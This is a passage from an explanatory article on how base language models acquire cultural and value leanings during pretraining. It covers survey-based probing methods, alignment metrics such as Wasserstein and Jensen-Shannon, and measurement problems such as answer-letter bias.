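# Cultural and value priors of base language models before post-training

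## What is a base model, and how could it have cultural values?

A base model is a language model that has learned to continue text but has not yet been tuned into an assistant. Developers build a chatbot by first training a base model on a very large collection of books, web pages, forum threads and code, and then teaching it to answer requests. Research on the cultural leanings of AI has mostly looked at finished chatbots, since those are what people use. But a leaning can come from either stage, and anyone who wants to change it needs to know which. Studying the base model separately means asking whose values its text resembles, how to measure that, where the resemblance comes from, and how wide a range of people the model can already write as.

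### Predicting the next token

The first stage of training, pretraining, has a simple objective. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the network's parameters so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of a whole passage:

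$$p_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3-32B model on 36 trillion tokens, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the prompt, and repeats, so two runs on the same prompt usually give different texts.

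A base model picks up values, though its training procedure doesn't refer to them, because people wrote most of the text, and predicting what a person will write next is easier with some model of that person. *The persona selection model*, a 2026 post from the AI company Anthropic, illustrates this with a short story that the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants too, and David writes her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Similarly, predicting the next comment in a forum thread depends on who is arguing and what such a person tends to think. The post calls a simulated character a "persona". Below, the word means a kind of speaker, with a background and views, whose text the model can continue.

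### From base model to assistant

Post-training covers the later stages that make an assistant. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, describe the usual two. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect instructions $x$ with good example responses $y$, and train the model to minimize

$$-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the response. This is still next-token prediction, only on a small and carefully chosen set of texts. Preference optimization usually comes next. Its data are pairs of responses to the same instruction, with a record of which one the annotators preferred. A common method, proximal policy optimization, trains a separate reward model on those preferences and then adjusts the language model to maximize

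$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty, scaled by $\beta$, that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model before this stage. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

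Post-training can change the values a model expresses. Bhatia and colleagues illustrate this with the question "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", to which the base model responds neutrally and the post-trained model responds in favour of immigration. A chatbot's answers therefore reflect both pretraining and post-training, and can't on their own show what pretraining contributed.

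Pretraining and post-training are also not fully separate. Recent pretraining data include text that chat models wrote, and a base model can act as a rudimentary assistant without post-training. *The persona selection model* describes how Askell and colleagues did this in 2021 by putting fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, which made a helpful reply the most likely continuation.

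### One prompt, many continuations

A base model assigns probabilities to different continuations of a prompt rather than holding a single opinion. One such prompt is "My mother is 82 and can no longer live alone. The right thing for our family to do is". With invented numbers, the continuations in which the mother moves in with one of her children might have a total probability of 0.36, those with a care home 0.30, and those with paid help in her own home 0.24. The remaining 0.10 covers everything else, including texts in which the sentence turns out to be the opening of a novel or an item in a grammar exercise. One sample might recommend a care home and the next might call care homes a disgrace, so neither can be treated as the model's opinion.

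The value prior is this set of probabilities: those that a base model gives to different value-laden continuations before post-training. For a context $c$ and a stance $s$, such as "she should move in with us", it is the total probability of all the continuations $y$ that express the stance:

$$P(s\mid c)=\sum_{y\,\in\, s}p_\theta(y\mid c)$$

Nobody can add up every possible text, so researchers sample. Bhatia and colleagues drew five responses to each of 550 questions on 11 topics. They had another model, GPT-4o, rate how far each response supported, opposed or stayed neutral on its topic, and they call the average rating the model's value on that topic. For base models, they also added the word "Response:" after each question, because a model that only continues text may well follow a question with more questions if it has no such cue.

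A base model has a value prior only relative to a context, the $c$ in the formula. If the sentence about the mother appears in a parish newsletter from Manila, or in a leaflet from a Danish town council, the probabilities will presumably change.

### Defaults, range and knowledge

Much of that change comes from what the context implies about the writer. As an idealization (no network stores a tidy list of speakers), the value prior splits up by kind of speaker $k$:

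$$P(s\mid c)=\sum_k P(k\mid c)\,P(s\mid k,c)$$

The persona weight, $P(k\mid c)$, is the probability that the model assigns to persona $k$ in context $c$. The portrayal, $P(s\mid k,c)$, is how likely that persona is to take stance $s$ in that context.

The split helps distinguish a model's default values from its persona range, which people often confuse. Default values are the values a model expresses when the prompt names no person, group or country. Persona range is the set of personas it can express faithfully when the context calls for them.

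A model's default answer can differ greatly from its answer when the prompt identifies the writer's community. Suppose a model puts a weight of 0.9 on speakers who would take the mother in with probability 0.3, and a weight of 0.1 on speakers from a more family-centred community who would do so with probability 0.9. Its default probability is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36. If the prompt makes clear that the writer belongs to the second community, the probability rises to 0.9, which is accurate if real members of the community answer the same way. A second model has the same weights but gives the community a probability of 0.35 where it should be 0.9. Its default is 0.305, close to the first model's, but no prompt that identifies the community will produce a faithful answer. A test of defaults would barely distinguish the two models. The difference matters to a team that wants to serve the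 community, because the first model needs different weights on the two groups, while the second lacks the community's perspective.

Cultural knowledge is distinct from cultural values. Bhatia and colleagues separate value-laden questions from factual ones such as "What is the current immigration rate?" The share of old people in Vietnam who live with a son or daughter is likewise a matter of fact. A model can state it correctly and still recommend a care home for an ageing parent by default, or write unconvincing letters from those sons and daughters. A high score on a quiz about a culture therefore doesn't establish which values a model expresses by default or what range of values it can express convincingly.

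### WEIRD populations and the World Values Survey

To say whose values a model resembles, researchers need data on how people differ. The usual starting point is the label WEIRD, for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic, which describes the populations that psychologists have studied most. *Which Humans?*, by Atari, Xue and colleagues, summarizes research showing that WEIRD people tend to be more individualistic, trust strangers more, conform less, defer less to authority and show less loyalty to their local group. They also tend to complete the sentence "I am…" with personal attributes, while people elsewhere more often name social roles and relatives. The paper gives a reason to expect a WEIRD skew in language models: people outside these populations are less likely to be literate, to be online, or to produce text that AI companies can easily collect.

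Most of the comparisons rest on the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs about subjects such as family, religion, gender, trust, politics and migration. In each country, interviewers question a representative sample of adults, mostly face to face at home. The seventh wave ran from mid-2017 to early 2022, and after cleaning its data, Atari and colleagues had 94,278 respondents from 65 nations. Together with a sister project, the European Values Study, the survey covers 117 countries or territories and more than 638,000 respondents since 1981, according to *Variations and trends in cultural values across 105 countries, 1980 to 2020* (2020).

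The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel summarized these answers on a map with two axes. The vertical axis runs from traditional values at the bottom to secular-rational values at the top, and mainly reflects how much religion matters in a society. The horizontal axis runs from survival values on the left to self-expression values on the right. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes this axis as a measure of how free people are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives. According to a summary at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, the axes come from a statistical analysis of ten survey indicators and capture more than 70 percent of the variation between countries in those indicators. The question about the mother relates to both axes, since accounts of the map usually count close ties between parents and children among traditional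 values.

A country's position on the map is its national average relative to other national averages. It doesn't describe any one citizen, and two populations can share a position despite answering particular questions quite differently. Similarly, a model placed next to Sweden has two summary scores near the Swedish averages, but it could still differ from Swedes on almost any single question. Countries' relative positions have been very stable since the early 1980s, although richer and better-educated generations tend to move towards the upper right. The association calls that movement an "emancipatory moral progression", which is a value judgment that readers don't have to accept to use the map as a measure of distance.

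### National models on foreign bases

This matters in practice because many national and regional AI programmes adapt a base model built in another country. One example is Singapore's SEA-LION family, made for Southeast Asian languages. According to AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), the September 2026 release starts from Nemotron 3, a model family from the American chipmaker NVIDIA. The team ran continued pretraining, which resumes next-token prediction on new material, and then post-trained the result. For the smaller of the release's two models, continued pretraining used 150 billion tokens and took about 114 hours on 32 graphics processors, which partly explains why a team would adapt an existing model rather than train one from scratch.

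An adapted model inherits features from its base that are hard to change. The Singapore team kept NVIDIA's tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and found that it produces roughly five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as the previous SEA-LION tokenizer. A model could inherit a value prior in the same way, though it would be much harder to notice.

AI Singapore has also changed the model it builds on several times. The paper *SEA-LION* introduced an earlier generation based on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In November 2025 TechNode reported a switch to Alibaba's Qwen, with 100 billion additional tokens of Southeast Asian text, or about one for every 360 tokens that Qwen had already seen. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, a model card from May 2026, documents a version made from Qwen3.6-27B by post-training alone. Qwen3.6-27B already had switchable reasoning modes,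 so it was probably a post-trained model and not strictly a base model. The NVIDIA version followed four months later. If these starting models differ in their values, each switch may have changed the default values that users in the region encounter. The tests in the May model card seem unlikely to reveal such a change, because they include one for cultural knowledge, which the team scores by accuracy, but none that compares the model's answers with what people in the region tell pollsters.

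LatamGPT, a joint project of Latin American institutions, is built on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The team's 2026 model card on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, reports continued pretraining on about 297 billion tokens, with data from 20 countries, followed by supervised fine-tuning. The project aims to include "perspectives" from the region as well as data and knowledge, according to the entry in the OECD's *Latam-GPT* (2026). Published comparisons again mostly concern knowledge. *Local Knowledge at a Price*, by vgaraujov, reports that LatamGPT scored 45.81 on a broad Spanish-language exam, against 61.48 for Llama 3.1 70B, while its gains appeared in questions about the region. Neither result shows whose perspective the model writes from.

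Ukraine is doing the same with Gemma. According to *Ukraine Moves Toward a Sovereign AI Model*, on the government portal Digital State, the telecom operator Kyivstar is developing the model, and a first beta version is planned for spring 2026.

How much developers can change a base model depends on what post-training does to it. *The persona selection model* gives an influential account in which pretraining teaches the network a distribution over personas. In this account, each post-training example is evidence about which persona the assistant is, raising the weight of hypotheses that predicted the example and lowering the weight of the others. Anthropic's shorter statement, also titled *The persona selection model*, places the resulting refinements "roughly within the space of existing personas". The full post allows that post-training can also teach new skills, such as the syntax for operating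 software tools, which no persona in the pretraining data would know.

A stricter version of this idea, called the selection claim, is that fine-tuning can only select among behaviours and perspectives already present in the base model. If so, a team in Singapore or Santiago that fine-tunes a foreign base model could give more weight to a perspective the model already contains, but could not add a new one.

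## How are values read from a model that only continues text?

To find out whether a base model already contains a community's perspective, researchers need to get answers from it. The model may continue a bare survey question with more questions, so researchers write the beginning of a document whose most likely continuation is an answer. A chat model doesn't need this because it has been trained to treat its input as a request. For base models, researchers have mostly used a sentence with a missing word, a multiple-choice form, or an interview transcript.

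### Filling in the blank

Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022), in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, rewrote survey questions as sentences with one word missing. One of their sources, a values survey by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, asks how important it is to have enough time for personal or home life. The rewritten item is "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ___", and the score compares two words that could fill the blank, one for each end of the survey's scale:

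$$\text{score}=\log p(\text{important})-\log p(\text{unimportant})$$

In a hypothetical example, if the model gives "important" a probability of 0.08 and "unimportant" a probability of 0.002, "important" is 40 times as likely and the score is the natural log of 40, or about 3.7. A score of zero would mean the two words are equally likely.

The team did this for Hofstede's 24 questions and more than 200 from the World Values Survey, using mBERT, XLM and XLM-R, three pretrained models without post-training. These are older than the base models behind today's chatbots and work a little differently, because they are trained to predict words hidden anywhere in a text from the words on both sides.

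To compare cultures, the team translated the sentences into 13 languages and let each language stand for one country, such as Greek for Greece and Tagalog for the Philippines. It translated each sentence with the answer word in place to keep the grammar intact, then found and blanked out that word in the translation. Finally, it compared the models' ranking of the countries with the surveys' ranking and found only a weak match.

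The method assumes that the two chosen words capture the attitude. In the example above they share a probability of only 0.082, and the rest goes to other words such as "essential", which expresses the same view as "important" but isn't counted. "Unimportant" is also a fairly rare word, so almost any topic will look important. Ranking countries on the same question only partly removes this problem, because the corresponding words may be more or less common in Greek than in Tagalog. The comparison also assumes that text in a language reflects the values of the country's population. Two of the models were trained on Wikipedia, which is written by a small, unrepresentative group and mostly avoids opinions.

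A model that only continues text can't use the words after a blank, so the blank has to come at the end. Alternatively, researchers can write out each answer in full and compare the probabilities of the resulting texts. *OLMES* (2024), a standard for testing language models, calls this the completion or cloze format. An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so long answers tend to score lower than short ones, and testers usually correct for length. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, smaller base models need this format, while larger ones can also handle lettered options. The report uses whichever format gives the better result for each model. That is reasonable for factual questions, but questions about values have no correct answer to show which format worked.

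Models often give neutral answers to direct survey questions about values. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces such questions with situations. For example, a question about the importance of religion becomes a decision between two options for workplace policy, and the method compares the token probabilities of those options. In a check with human respondents, people's direct survey answers predicted their choices in the scenarios for most but not all of the values covered.

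### Reading the answer letters

The most common method keeps the survey's own answer options. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used 1,498 questions from the American Trends Panel, a US survey run by the Pew Research Center, to test nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, some of them base models and some post-trained. Each prompt gave the question, listed the options as A, B, C and so on, and ended with "Answer:". The researchers then measured the probability of each letter being the next token, without generating any text.

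Suppose a base model gives the four letters probabilities of 0.15, 0.09, 0.045 and 0.015. They add up to 0.30. The other 0.70 belongs to tokens that don't choose an option, such as a line break or the first word of a sentence. Dividing each letter's probability by 0.30 gives an answer distribution of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. In general, for option $i$ among the options $O$:

$$M(i)=\frac{p(i)}{\sum_{j\in O}p(j)}$$

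This step, renormalization, assumes that the discarded 0.70 would have split among the options in the same proportions. That may be wrong if, for example, the model tends to write a full sentence when it continues as someone with a complicated view and a letter when the view is simple. The total probability on the letters is therefore worth checking. Santurkar and colleagues found that it averaged at least 30 percent for every model and was notably higher for the post-trained ones. In one of their examples, a post-trained model asked to answer as a Democrat put more than 99 percent of its probability on the letters.

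When comparing the models with humans, the researchers left "Refused" out of the distribution and compared refusal rates separately. They also had to estimate some small probabilities, because the companies' interfaces returned only the most likely tokens (100 from OpenAI and 10 from AI21 Labs). If an answer's letter was missing from that list, they gave it the highest probability it could have had.

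The last words of a prompt can make the model more likely to continue with an answer letter. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) ends its prompt with "my answer would be (", after which a letter is nearly the only sensible continuation. The paper uses the same prompt for base and post-trained models. However, the prompt labels the speakers as a human and an assistant, so even the base model has to continue as an assistant, and its answers may differ from those it would give as an anonymous member of the public.

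Santurkar and colleagues put a description before the question to get a particular group's answers. The description could be an earlier survey item in which the respondent chose "Democrat", a short self-description, or an instruction to answer as a Democrat would. A base model can use the first two as evidence about who is answering. The third relies on instruction-following, which post-training is meant to teach, although a base model may still use the instruction as a hint.

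Some researchers now advise against using token probabilities to simulate survey respondents. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways of getting answers from ten post-trained models, using 32 million simulated responses. They scored how well the models predicted individual respondents' votes in Germany's 2017 election, on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights every party equally. Making the model fill in a structured form that accepts only valid answers raised the score by 0.24 compared with reading the first token. *QSTN* (2025), which presents software for such experiments, recommends avoiding token-probability methods altogether. This advice doesn't carry over directly to base models. Token probabilities work poorly partly because chat models often begin with a phrase such as "My answer is", and the better methods depend on formatting instructions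 that a base model may not follow.

### Interviewing the model

The third method removes the answer options and lets the model answer in its own words. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, give the base model the start of an interview transcript. The interviewer asks how the participant would describe their household's financial situation, and the text ends right after the label for the participant's reply. To get a Democrat's answer, the researchers insert an earlier exchange in which the interviewer asks about politics and the participant replies "I am a Democrat."

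The base model generates 100 replies to each survey question. A second language model, the judge, assigns each reply to one of the survey's answer options or marks it as unusable. The judge is instructed to look at the first part of a reply, because a base model often goes on to write the interviewer's next question. If 50 of 80 usable replies fit the first option, the base model's share for that option is 0.625.

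This avoids letters, whose probabilities can depend on the order of the options, and it produces text that a person can read and check. It also adds a new source of error, the judge. On a sample of 200 replies, the judge agreed with a member of the research team 74 percent of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

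Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.66, which implies a chance agreement of about 24 percent. Kappa rose to 0.72 for the 146 replies that both the judge and the person assigned to an option, so some of the disagreement was about whether a reply was usable.

On average, the three base models gave usable replies 79 to 87 percent of the time. Leaving out the rest resembles renormalization, since it assumes that the unusable replies would have split the same way as the usable ones. That assumption seems milder for a fifth of the replies than for 70 percent of the probability, but a judge might still reject rambling or ambivalent answers more often than firm ones.

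The researchers prompted the chat versions of these models differently, instructing them to simulate a survey participant. When the prompt named no group, they also asked for answers that "reflect the full range of American opinion". They raised the chat models' sampling temperature to 1.5, which makes unlikely words more likely. Both changes should, if anything, help the chat models vary their answers. But this kind of comparison measures each model together with its prompt, so post-training may not explain every difference.

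An interview can also give the model much more context than one line about party membership. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) has base models write long life stories in the form of interviews, which another language model reviews. The model then answers the survey question as the character in the story. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, uses descriptions of about 60 words based on real World Values Survey respondents and asks for a single number on the question's scale. The base model gets the same content as a chat model, laid out as plain text to complete. It gave a readable answer in 9,988 of 10,000 cases, so a base model can keep to a simple format if the prompt sets it up well.

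### Scoring the match when answers have an order

The last two methods each produce a distribution over the survey's options. Researchers then compare this with a human group's distribution, which they get by counting respondents' answers, usually with weights that correct for people underrepresented in the survey.

Most survey options have an order, such as "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much" and "not at all". Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal". A model that always answers "a fair amount" is close, and one that always answers "not at all" is as far off as possible. Many standard measures would treat the two models as equally wrong. Total variation distance, for example, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the group's and the model's shares for each option. It equals 1 for both models because neither ever gives the group's answer.

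Santurkar and colleagues therefore use the 1-Wasserstein distance, or WD. One can picture each distribution as piles of sand on numbered positions. The distance is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where moving all the sand by one position costs 1. For $N$ ordered options, with $H$ for the human group and $M$ for the model, it is the sum of the gaps between running totals:

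$$\mathrm{WD}(H,M)=\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\left|\sum_{j=1}^{i}\bigl(H(j)-M(j)\bigr)\right|$$

The largest possible distance is $N-1$, when all the sand has to move from one end to the other. Dividing by it puts every question on the same scale. The opinion alignment score is then the average over the set of questions $Q$:

$$A=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{WD}(H_q,M_q)}{N_q-1}\right)$$

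A score of 1 means the distributions match exactly on every question, and 0 means they are as far apart as possible on every question.

For example, a group's answers might split 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03 across the four options, while the model above gives 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. After the first option, the running totals are 0.70 and 0.50, a gap of 0.20. After the second they are 0.90 and 0.80, a gap of 0.10, and after the third 0.97 and 0.95, a gap of 0.02. The distance is the sum of these gaps, 0.32, and the score for this question is 1 − 0.32/3, or about 0.89.

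A model with no information about the group also scores well above zero, so that score is weaker evidence of a good match than it seems. On the same question, a model that gives each of the four options a probability of 0.25 has gaps of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.22, and scores 0.64. On the 59 economic questions that Grief-Albert and colleagues used, evenly spread answers had an average distance of 0.582 across the groups tested, which corresponds to a score of about 0.81. A score therefore means little without such a baseline, and a difference of a few hundredths can matter.

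The score also treats neighbouring options as equally far apart, though the step from "not too much" to "not at all" may be a bigger change of opinion than the step from "a great deal" to "a fair amount". When a survey lists a middle option such as "neither good nor bad" last, Santurkar and colleagues place it halfway between the others.

### Jensen-Shannon similarity in cross-country work

The answers to some survey questions have no natural order, so counting the positions between them would be meaningless. One question in Pew's international surveys asks whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable, not a moral issue, or dependent on the situation. Ryan and colleagues report that 47 percent of Americans chose "not a moral issue" and 86 percent of Jordanians chose "morally unacceptable".

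Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, introduced the measure that much cross-country research has since followed. They collected 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey, and tested a post-trained model from Anthropic. Their measure compares each distribution with the midpoint between the two, $R=\tfrac{1}{2}(H+M)$:

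$$\mathrm{JS}(H,M)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i H(i)\log_2\frac{H(i)}{R(i)}+\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i M(i)\log_2\frac{M(i)}{R(i)}$$

This is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no option. Comparing each distribution with the midpoint keeps the result finite even if an option has zero probability in one distribution but not the other.

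The literature is inconsistent about the last step. Durmus and colleagues subtract the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence, from 1. Ryan and colleagues say that they follow the same method but describe it as 1 minus the divergence. *CultureBank* (2024), a project that collects cultural knowledge from online communities, writes out the version with the square root. This changes the numbers considerably, as the four-option example shows:

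| Human group and model | Opinion alignment score | 1 − JS divergence | 1 − JS distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The worked example above | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Same group; model spreads its answers evenly | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Whole group answers A; model always answers B | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole group answers A; model always answers D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A similarity of 0.82 in one paper may thus describe a closer match than 0.89 in another. The last two rows show the effect of ignoring the order of answers. Many of the cross-country questions have ordered answers, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", but the Jensen-Shannon measures treat a shift to a neighbouring answer the same as a shift to the opposite end of the scale. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares models with public opinion in Asia, uses another measure, the Hellinger distance, so figures from different studies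 are rarely comparable without recalculation.

### Emulation and estimation

With all three procedures, researchers look for values in how a model writes. They could instead ask the model what people think. Grief-Albert and colleagues call these two tasks emulation and estimation. In emulation, the model generates many individual answers in character, which together form an opinion distribution. In estimation, it directly predicts what share of a population would give each answer.

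A survey might ask whether an 82-year-old mother should move in with her children. To emulate Vietnamese opinion, a model might write 100 replies as Vietnamese respondents, with 70 saying she should. To estimate that opinion, it would state once that 70 percent of Vietnamese adults think she should. Reading the probabilities of the answer letters usually counts as emulation, because they are the shares each letter would get if the model gave a very large number of one-letter answers.

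A base model also needs a different prompt when the task is to estimate how a population would answer a question. Grief-Albert and colleagues write the opening of a text that presents the estimated distribution of answers, include the question and its options, and stop where the first percentage should appear. They average several completions because a base model's figures vary from one to the next. They instruct the chat model to return whole-number percentages that add up to 100, and they take only one answer from it.

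A model's next-token probabilities can differ from a distribution that the model can describe correctly. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) showed this for post-trained models in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. The prompt gave a biased coin's probability of landing heads and asked for a flip. The model's probabilities for "H" and "T" were far from the stated ones, although it could give the right probability in words and write out a sequence of 30 flips in roughly the right proportions.

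Survey questions gave a similar result. GPT-4's average total variation distance from the human answers was 0.550 with letter probabilities, 0.278 when it wrote out a sequence of 30 answers, and 0.229 when it stated percentages. The letter probabilities were less accurate than evenly spread answers, which would have had a distance of 0.363. GPT-4's error was about 21 percent higher when it wrote out answers than when it stated percentages, a difference Meister and colleagues call the knowledge-to-simulation gap.

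These figures may not hold for base models. Durmus and colleagues note that post-training tends to concentrate a model's probability on a single option. That would make letter probabilities look especially bad. In the paired tests by Grief-Albert and colleagues, the base models were better at emulation, while the chat versions were usually better at estimation.

When a study reports that a model "represents" a country, the meaning depends on the task the study used. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), for example, measures the percentages a model states, partly because letter probabilities are usually much more concentrated than human opinion. A good result on this task is evidence of cultural knowledge, but emulation is the relevant test for the value prior and the persona range.

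## Do a base model's survey answers measure values?

A base model gives some probability to every answer letter, so researchers can calculate an alignment score for it even if its answers have nothing to do with the question. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) argue that models' answers are largely unrelated to the questions. They gave 43 models, with between 110 million and 175 billion parameters, 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. The models included base models, such as GPT-2, GPT-3, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and post-trained ones. The questions ask for facts about a person, such as sex, income and health insurance, rather than opinions. The researchers could compare each model's answer distribution on a question with the answers of about 3.2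 million people.

### The pull towards the letter A

Americans split almost evenly on the survey's question about sex, but most answer no to the question of whether they gave birth in the past 12 months. A model that reflected the population would spread its answers on the first question and concentrate them on the second. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the spread with normalized entropy, which for $k$ options with probabilities $p_i$ is

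$$H=-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\log p_i}{\log k}$$

Normalized entropy is 0 if one option has all the probability and 1 if all the options are equally likely. Each base model had similar entropy on both questions, but entropy varied much more between models and tended to rise with model size.

The answer letters explained most of this. The researchers listed the answers in every possible order, or up to 5,000 orders for the longest questions, while keeping the letters in alphabetical order. On a question with $k$ answers, a model that responded only to their content would then choose A in $1/k$ of cases on average. The researchers call the difference between the model's probability of choosing A and $1/k$ the A-bias. It was substantial in every model, and about as strong in post-trained models as in base models. Many models with a few billion parameters or fewer chose A almost regardless of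 the answer next to it. Such a model seems to represent a population of men or of women depending on whether "male" or "female" is listed first.

A model predicting the next token after "Answer:" may favour "A" partly because it is also an English article that often begins a sentence. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers relabelled option B as "I", which begins sentences even more often, and small models moved to "I". Labels with more similar frequencies, such as R, S and N, somewhat reduced the effect of the label, but an answer's position in the list then mattered more.

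Models also differ in which answer positions they favour. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that Phi-3-mini, a small post-trained model, favoured later options, and that reversing the answer scale moved its average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers therefore can't apply one standard correction to every model's answers.

People also respond to order and wording, so some of these shifts could in principle make a model more humanlike. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* with 2,578 pairs of questions and nine models, including the base versions of Llama 2. The second question in each pair included either a change known to shift human answers in a particular direction or one that doesn't affect them, such as a few typos. No model's answers shifted in the human direction for all five kinds of change,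 and typos shifted every model's answers.

People are more willing to say that something should not be allowed than that it should be forbidden. The three base Llama 2 models instead gave the "forbid" answer more often, by 42 to 60 percentage points. A bias towards option A may well explain this, since "yes, forbid it" was option A and "no, don't allow it" was option B.

### When the answers are close to even

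Averaging over answer orders cancels a model's bias towards particular answer letters and keeps any response to the content. For example, if a model gives the first of two answers a probability of 0.8 when that answer is "yes" and 0.7 when it is "no", then "yes" has a probability of 0.8 in one order and 0.3 in the other. The average is 0.55, a slight lean towards "yes".

In the census study, base models of every size had a normalized entropy close to 1 on every question, meaning their answers were spread almost evenly across the options. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then repeated the test with about 1,500 opinion questions from the American Trends Panel and about 2,300 from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. Every model's answers were closer to an even spread than to the answers of any of roughly 60 American groups or 60 national populations.

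This undermines comparisons between groups. Suppose one group is divided on a four-option question, with shares of 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15, while the group from the earlier worked example is fairly united, with 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03. A model that gives each option 0.25 favors none of them. Its running totals differ from the divided group's by 0.10, 0.15 and 0.10, a distance of 0.35, so its opinion alignment score is 1 − 0.35/3, or about 0.88. With the united group, it scores only 0.64. A researcher might conclude that the model represents the divided group much better. The second row of the table adds a model that leans the same way as the united group.

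| Model's answers | Score with the divided group | Score with the united group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

The leaning model's two scores are almost equal, so its lean is visible only in comparison with the even answers in the row above. Its score is 0.25 higher than theirs for the united group and 0.02 lower for the divided one.

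In the real surveys, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a strong correlation between a group's entropy and its apparent alignment with a model, and the same groups ranked as most aligned with nearly every model. The ranking thus depends more on how divided each group is than on the model. This could explain why some of the groups in Santurkar and colleagues' study appeared closest to base models. Similarly, *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models placed all countries near the middle of nearly every cultural dimension, so a country that really is near the middle looks well represented.

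The census study is strong evidence against ranking groups by raw scores, but weaker evidence that base models have no leanings. Normalized entropy barely changes near its maximum. A 60–40 split still has an entropy of 0.97, so values "close to 1" are compatible with modest leanings. The format may also hide leanings that would appear in ordinary text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that small models choose A so often because they haven't learned to handle lettered questions. A prompt with a question, lettered options and "Answer:" also looks like an exam, which gives a model little basis for predicting one letter over another.

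In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) asked models about topics such as euthanasia and women's rights in several ways and measured how much the answers differed. On questions about the same topic, the average inconsistency was 0.12 for the base version of Llama 3, 0.19 for its chat version and 0.29 for human participants, with a maximum possible value of about 0.46. But the base model's low figure could reflect either a stable view or no view at all, because a model that always split its answers evenly would score 0.

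Simulated respondents could closely match real answers on every question and still be unrealistic, because a person's answers to different questions are also related. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had each model fill in the whole census questionnaire up to 100,000 times, with the earlier answers from the same questionnaire in the prompt. A simple classifier could tell these respondents from real ones more than 90 percent of the time.

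### How far the test itself moves a model

Post-trained models depart more from even answers, but the departures depend heavily on how researchers ask. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave 12 post-trained models the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. They varied the random seed, a number that fixes the random draws when a program generates text, and they varied the instructions, using three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) and ten descriptions of the respondent. For each model $m$ and question $q$ they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

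$$\mathrm{NSR}(m,q)=\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q)+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

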